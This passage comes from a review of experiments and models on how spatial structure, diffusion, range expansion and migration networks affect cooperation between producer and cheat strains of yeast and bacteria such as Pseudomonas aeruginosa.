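| almost none | 0% | 35% |
| 26 | 50% | 61% |
| 100 | 79% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 98% |

The model sets the cost at 7%, so producers grow faster than cheats when they are rare and slower when they are common. The outcome depends on the number of producers per microlitre as well as their share of the population. In a denser culture, the same share of producers releases more sugar, so the population settles at a lower share of producers.

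Producers also survive in some well-mixed bacterial cultures. When *P. aeruginosa* has only the milk protein casein to feed on, it must secrete an enzyme to digest the casein. According to *Bacterial Quorum Sensing and Microbial Community Interactions*, mutants that exploit the others' enzyme appear within 100 generations, rise to between 25% and 50% of the population and stay there. The review attributes this limit to a policing mechanism.

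Producers can also evolve to share less, so an increase in producers doesn't always mean more sharing. In *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, Raj and Saini (2024) grew yeast producers and cheats together for about 200 generations. Producers became more common in every parallel population, and all of these populations had duplicated stretches of DNA that probably helped cells keep more of the sugar.

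MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that yeast populations gave the highest yield when they contained both producers and cheats. One likely reason is that when sugar is abundant, yeast uses it less efficiently, so beyond some point more invertase leads to waste. About a tenth of yeast strains are cheats, according to Meadows (2010), in *The Upside of Slackers*. These strains would look like a failure of cooperation under most models in the earlier sections, which assume that full cooperation is best for the group.

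### Separating relatedness from competition

In theory, competition between relatives can cancel the benefit of living near them. Griffin, West and Buckling (2004) separated the two effects in an experiment with siderophore producers and cheats. They grew *P. aeruginosa* in many separate cultures and used the resulting cells to start new ones. Some cultures began with a single clone and others with more than one.

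The researchers also varied the scale of competition. Under global competition, they pooled all the cultures before choosing the next founders, so more productive cultures supplied more founders. Under local competition, every culture supplied the same number.

The review *War and peace* reports that producers outcompeted cheats when each culture was founded by a single clone, and that cheats won when cultures were founded by several. Local competition made conditions worse for producers. Suppose half the cultures contain only producers, the other half contain only cheats, and the producer cultures grow twice as large. Producers then make up two-thirds of the next founders under global competition, but only half under local competition, because each culture contributes the same number of founders regardless of its size.

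Cooperation can fail even in separate patches if it is too great a burden on the cooperators. In *Cost of cooperation rules selection for cheats in bacterial metapopulations*, Dumas and Kümmerli found that cheats readily evolved in patchy populations of *P. aeruginosa* when iron was scarce everywhere. They attribute this to the severe shortage, which probably forced producers to make more siderophores.

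### Thick media and goods that diffuse

Kümmerli and colleagues (2009) kept relatives together by thickening the growth medium. In thicker media, siderophore producers did better relative to cheats. But thickening also slowed the spread of siderophores, so producers kept more of what they made. *Bacterial cooperation in the wild and in the clinic* points out that siderophore production then becomes less cooperative and more selfish. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the producers' advantage came from helping relatives.

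Le Gac and Doebeli (2010) found no such advantage for *E. coli* that release colicins, toxins that kill competing bacteria. Allen, Gore and Nowak (2013), in *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods*, attribute the difference to how far the products spread. Thickening the medium restricted the cells' movement in both experiments, but colicins still diffused quickly, so their benefits did not stay near the producers.

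Allen and colleagues' model places cells on a network and lets each molecule of the good wander from cell to cell until one of them uses it. The average number of steps a molecule takes is λ. If a producer makes a total benefit b at a cost c, selection favours producers under death-birth updating when

b/c > 1/(φ₀ + φ₁)

where φ₀ is the share of the good that the producer keeps and φ₁ is the average share that each of its neighbours gets. As in the network theory, competitors are two steps apart, so the benefits that matter most are those that stay very close to the producer.

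The table gives the required b/c for large populations, calculated from their formulas.

| Average steps before use (λ) | Well-mixed | Square lattice | Line of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 10 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 31 | 12.0 | 4.4 |

Structure lowers the requirement for cooperation in every row, but it makes little difference when producers keep almost all of what they make, because there is then hardly a dilemma. Faster diffusion increases the structured population's relative advantage but makes cooperation harder in absolute terms. Cooperation is easiest on a line and becomes harder as cells gain neighbours and colonies grow in more dimensions, so the model predicts less cooperation in a three-dimensional clump than in a flat colony.

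Allen and colleagues estimate that λ is about 3 for yeast, because sugar travels about three cell lengths before a cell absorbs it. This may be too low, because λ counts steps, and a molecule that moves at random needs about nine one-cell steps, on average, to end up three cells away. With λ = 9, a flat colony would need a b/c of about 5 instead of 2.7.

The well-mixed column also doesn't describe a shaken flask, because a producer in the model keeps a quarter of its sugar when λ = 3, while one in a real shaken culture keeps about 1%. An experiment that compares a flask with a colony therefore varies both which cells are neighbours and how much sugar each producer keeps.

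Some of the good may also decay or escape before any cell can use it. Allen and colleagues show that decay always hinders cooperation, because the loss in total benefit outweighs the advantage producers gain from the benefit staying closer to them. If the good decays as fast as cells use it, the required b/c on a square lattice with λ = 3 rises from 2.7 to 3.8.

### Producers at the edge of a growing colony

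Yeast producers on sucrose can have an advantage because they are rare, so their success in a colony doesn't prove that structure helped them. In *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013) removed this advantage by using a richer medium in which cheats could grow without producers. They also made the cheats resistant to cycloheximide, a drug that slows yeast growth. Adding more of the drug slowed only the producers, which increased the growth disadvantage of cooperating.

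In shaken cultures with the drug, the producers' share fell from every starting level, although producers grew faster than cheats when each type grew alone. Van Dyken and colleagues then placed drops of mixed cells, between 1% and 99% of them producers, on a gel. The producers' share at first fell about as fast as in liquid, but then rose as the colonies expanded. Producers could spread from 1% or 10% of the population over a range of drug concentrations.

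Only a few cells at a colony's edge supply the descendants that occupy new ground, so the edge soon divided by chance into sectors that each contained a single type. Producer sectors then grew outwards faster and widened as neighbouring sectors narrowed, which Van Dyken and colleagues call "survival of the fastest". On glucose, which yeast can use without invertase, producers grown with the drug instead declined from a starting share of 90%.

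The theory shows how expansion can protect producers even though cheats beat them wherever the two mix. The speed of a front is proportional to the square root of the growth rate behind it. With the benefit of 0.5 and cost of 0.1 used in the simulations, a front of producers advances 18% faster than a front of cheats. Cheats invading the producers' territory from behind move at about 27% of the speed of the producers' front, so they can't catch up.

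In the simulations, producers expanding along a single line, where neighbouring sectors can't compete for new ground, never did better at the front than chance would predict. They did much better on a two-dimensional surface, so sorting the types into sectors was not enough by itself to favour producers. Their advantage also lasts only while the population keeps expanding.

Datta, Korolev and colleagues (*Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation*, 2013) found a similar advantage in yeast populations linked by migration, where producers became more common at the front and could outrun an invading wave of cheats. Korolev, Datta and Gore (*Eco-evolutionary feedback during range expansions*, 2014) describe how a mixed wave can split into a wave of producers followed by a wave of cheats. Low density at the front probably contributed to the producers' advantage,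 because sparse populations favour yeast producers even without sectors.

### Patterns that exclude cheats

Clustering with relatives is less obviously useful when two different types cooperate. In *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating*, Momeni, Waite and Shou (2013) engineered two yeast strains that each released a nutrient the other needed. A third strain used one of the nutrients but released nothing, and it grew about 2% faster than the cooperator it competed with.

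The three strains started in equal numbers at random positions on a gel. After six to eight generations, cooperators outnumbered cheats. When the researchers supplied both nutrients, so that no strain needed a partner, cheats outnumbered cooperators.

Cooperators fed their partners, which then grew over and among them. Cheats did not feed the partners, so they ended up isolated at the edges of the mixed clusters. Assortment here came from the effects of cooperation on growth as well as from offspring staying near their parents.

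Momeni and colleagues mixed six communities daily and got less consistent results than expected. Cooperators won in some and cheats in others, depending on which strain first acquired a mutation that helped it cope with scarce nutrients. The researchers therefore repeated the test with strains that had already adapted. This time, cheats won in liquid and in mixed colonies, while cooperators won in undisturbed colonies.

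Structure protected cooperators only under certain conditions. Cells needed open space to form the pattern, so cooperators gained an advantage at the expanding edge of a dense colony but not in its crowded centre. Cheats won in simulations where the nutrients spread instantly to every cell. In one experiment, cheats that had evolved to take up scarce nutrients very efficiently won even in an undisturbed colony.

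### Swarms that carry cheats with them

Expansion can have the opposite effect in bacteria that move. *P. aeruginosa* can swarm across a surface by secreting substances that lubricate it. *The collapse of cooperation during range expansion of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that, over repeated cycles of growth, cheats invaded populations that spread across a solid medium but not those that grew in well-mixed liquid.

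Luo and colleagues explain that expansion prolonged cooperative swarming, which gave cheats more opportunity to exploit it. The models in the earlier sections usually can't produce this effect because their cooperators behave the same way on a network as in a well-mixed population. In the experiment, structure changed how much the bacteria cooperated as well as who benefited.

The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* shows why a moving front may not exclude cheats. Mutants that don't make a lubricant called surfactin can't swarm alone, but they can travel with producers and help cover the whole plate. *Nonkin interactions between Bacillus subtilis soil isolates* describes six populations in which researchers repeatedly used cells from the edge of one swarm to start the next. The mutants spread until the populations could no longer swarm.

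Yeast cells, by contrast, don't move by themselves. Growth pushes them outwards, which keeps relatives together. Van Dyken and colleagues warn that their mechanism fails if cells travel far enough to prevent sectors from forming, as they may when swarming. In most of the mixtures tested in *Co-Swarming and Local Collapse*, mutants made up most of the cells at the front of *P. aeruginosa* swarms after 24 hours.

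Limited movement doesn't always protect cooperators from cheats. In *Quorum-sensing and cheating in bacterial biofilms*, Popat, Crusz and colleagues found that cheats exploited cooperators in biofilms, which are dense communities of bacteria attached to a surface, and reduced growth more there than in free-floating populations.

### Random and directed movement

In *Pattern Formation in a Spatial Public Goods Dilemma*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study movement using a mathematical model that tracks cooperators, defectors and the amount of the public good at each place. Cooperators produce the good, both types consume it, and crowding reduces the growth of both.

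Without spatial patterns, cooperators and defectors coexist. Under the model's default values, defectors grow faster than cooperators where the good is plentiful and more slowly where it is scarce. Their growth rates are equal when cooperators make up about 70% of the population.

Movement can break up this even mixture in two ways. If defectors wander at random much faster than cooperators, patches form with different amounts of the good. This tends to increase both cooperation and the total amount of the good across the whole area. Patches can also form if cooperators move strongly towards places with more of the good, but then cooperation and the total amount of the good tend to fall.

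Defectors that move at random probably do worse because many leave the places where cooperators make the good. But cooperators that move toward the good crowd together in places that also suit defectors. The result for random movement doesn't conflict with Allen and colleagues' finding that diffusion makes cooperation harder, because it is the good that spreads more widely in their model and the defectors that spread more widely in Zhao and colleagues' model.

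Zhao and colleagues chose growth and death rates that let cooperators and defectors coexist even without spatial patterns, so the results may not apply where defectors would otherwise take over. No experiment described here tests the prediction. A test would need to vary cell movement without changing how far the good diffuses, and thickening the medium changes both.

### How closely the experiments match the models

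Limdi and colleagues came closest to building one of the networks used in theoretical models. They grew yeast in sets of ten wells. In some sets, they moved cells each day between one central well and nine side wells, forming a star. In others, they moved cells between every pair of wells or kept the wells isolated.

Whatever their starting share, producers settled at about 8% in the isolated and fully connected wells, but at about twice that in the stars. This difference came from cell density rather than assortment. Each day, 60% of the cells in every well migrated. If all wells in a star started with equal numbers, one round of migration would leave each side well with 47% of its original number and the central well with 5.8 times its original number. Producers did better in the thinly populated side wells, and migration from those wells eventually raised the producers' share in the central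 well too.

Network models usually keep one individual at every site, so they exclude this effect. Despite their extra producers, the stars survived some stresses better than the isolated wells and others worse. When Limdi and colleagues diluted the cultures 1,300-fold each day, all four sets of isolated wells survived but none of the three stars did. After a one-day salt shock under milder dilution, all three stars recovered, while four of the five isolated sets died out.

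Microbial experiments also differ from the models in how cells compete, because cells in a growing colony compete mainly for empty ground rather than for a dead neighbour's place. Selection is often strong, and group size varies with how far the good diffuses. A match between an experiment and a network model therefore supports the general mechanism more than any particular threshold.

The type of game can change during an experiment. Hol, Galajda and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial Structure Facilitates Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, grew cooperating and cheating *E. coli* in mixed flasks and in tiny structured habitats. Structure made coexistence more stable. In the flasks, the payoffs changed markedly over time and eventually became those of a prisoner's dilemma, so a single benefit curve would not describe the whole experiment.

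None of these experiments varies structure and the shape of the benefit curve independently. Van Dyken and colleagues varied structure and cost, and removed the benefit in their glucose control, but they did not compare synergy with discounting. Limdi and colleagues varied the network but kept a benefit that levelled off. Zhu and colleagues' prediction about rare synergistic groups therefore remains untested in microbes, as in people.

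Experiments with yeast could test whether structure makes it harder for rare cooperators to spread when benefits are discounted, as theory predicts under pairwise comparison. Benefits are already discounted in the sucrose medium where producers and cheats coexist. But cheats can't colonise new ground alone in that medium, which would give producers a separate advantage in a growing colony. The test would therefore need a population that stays in place without expanding. *Optogenetic spatial patterning of cooperation in yeast populations* describes a technique that could help by using light to control where yeast cells cooperate.
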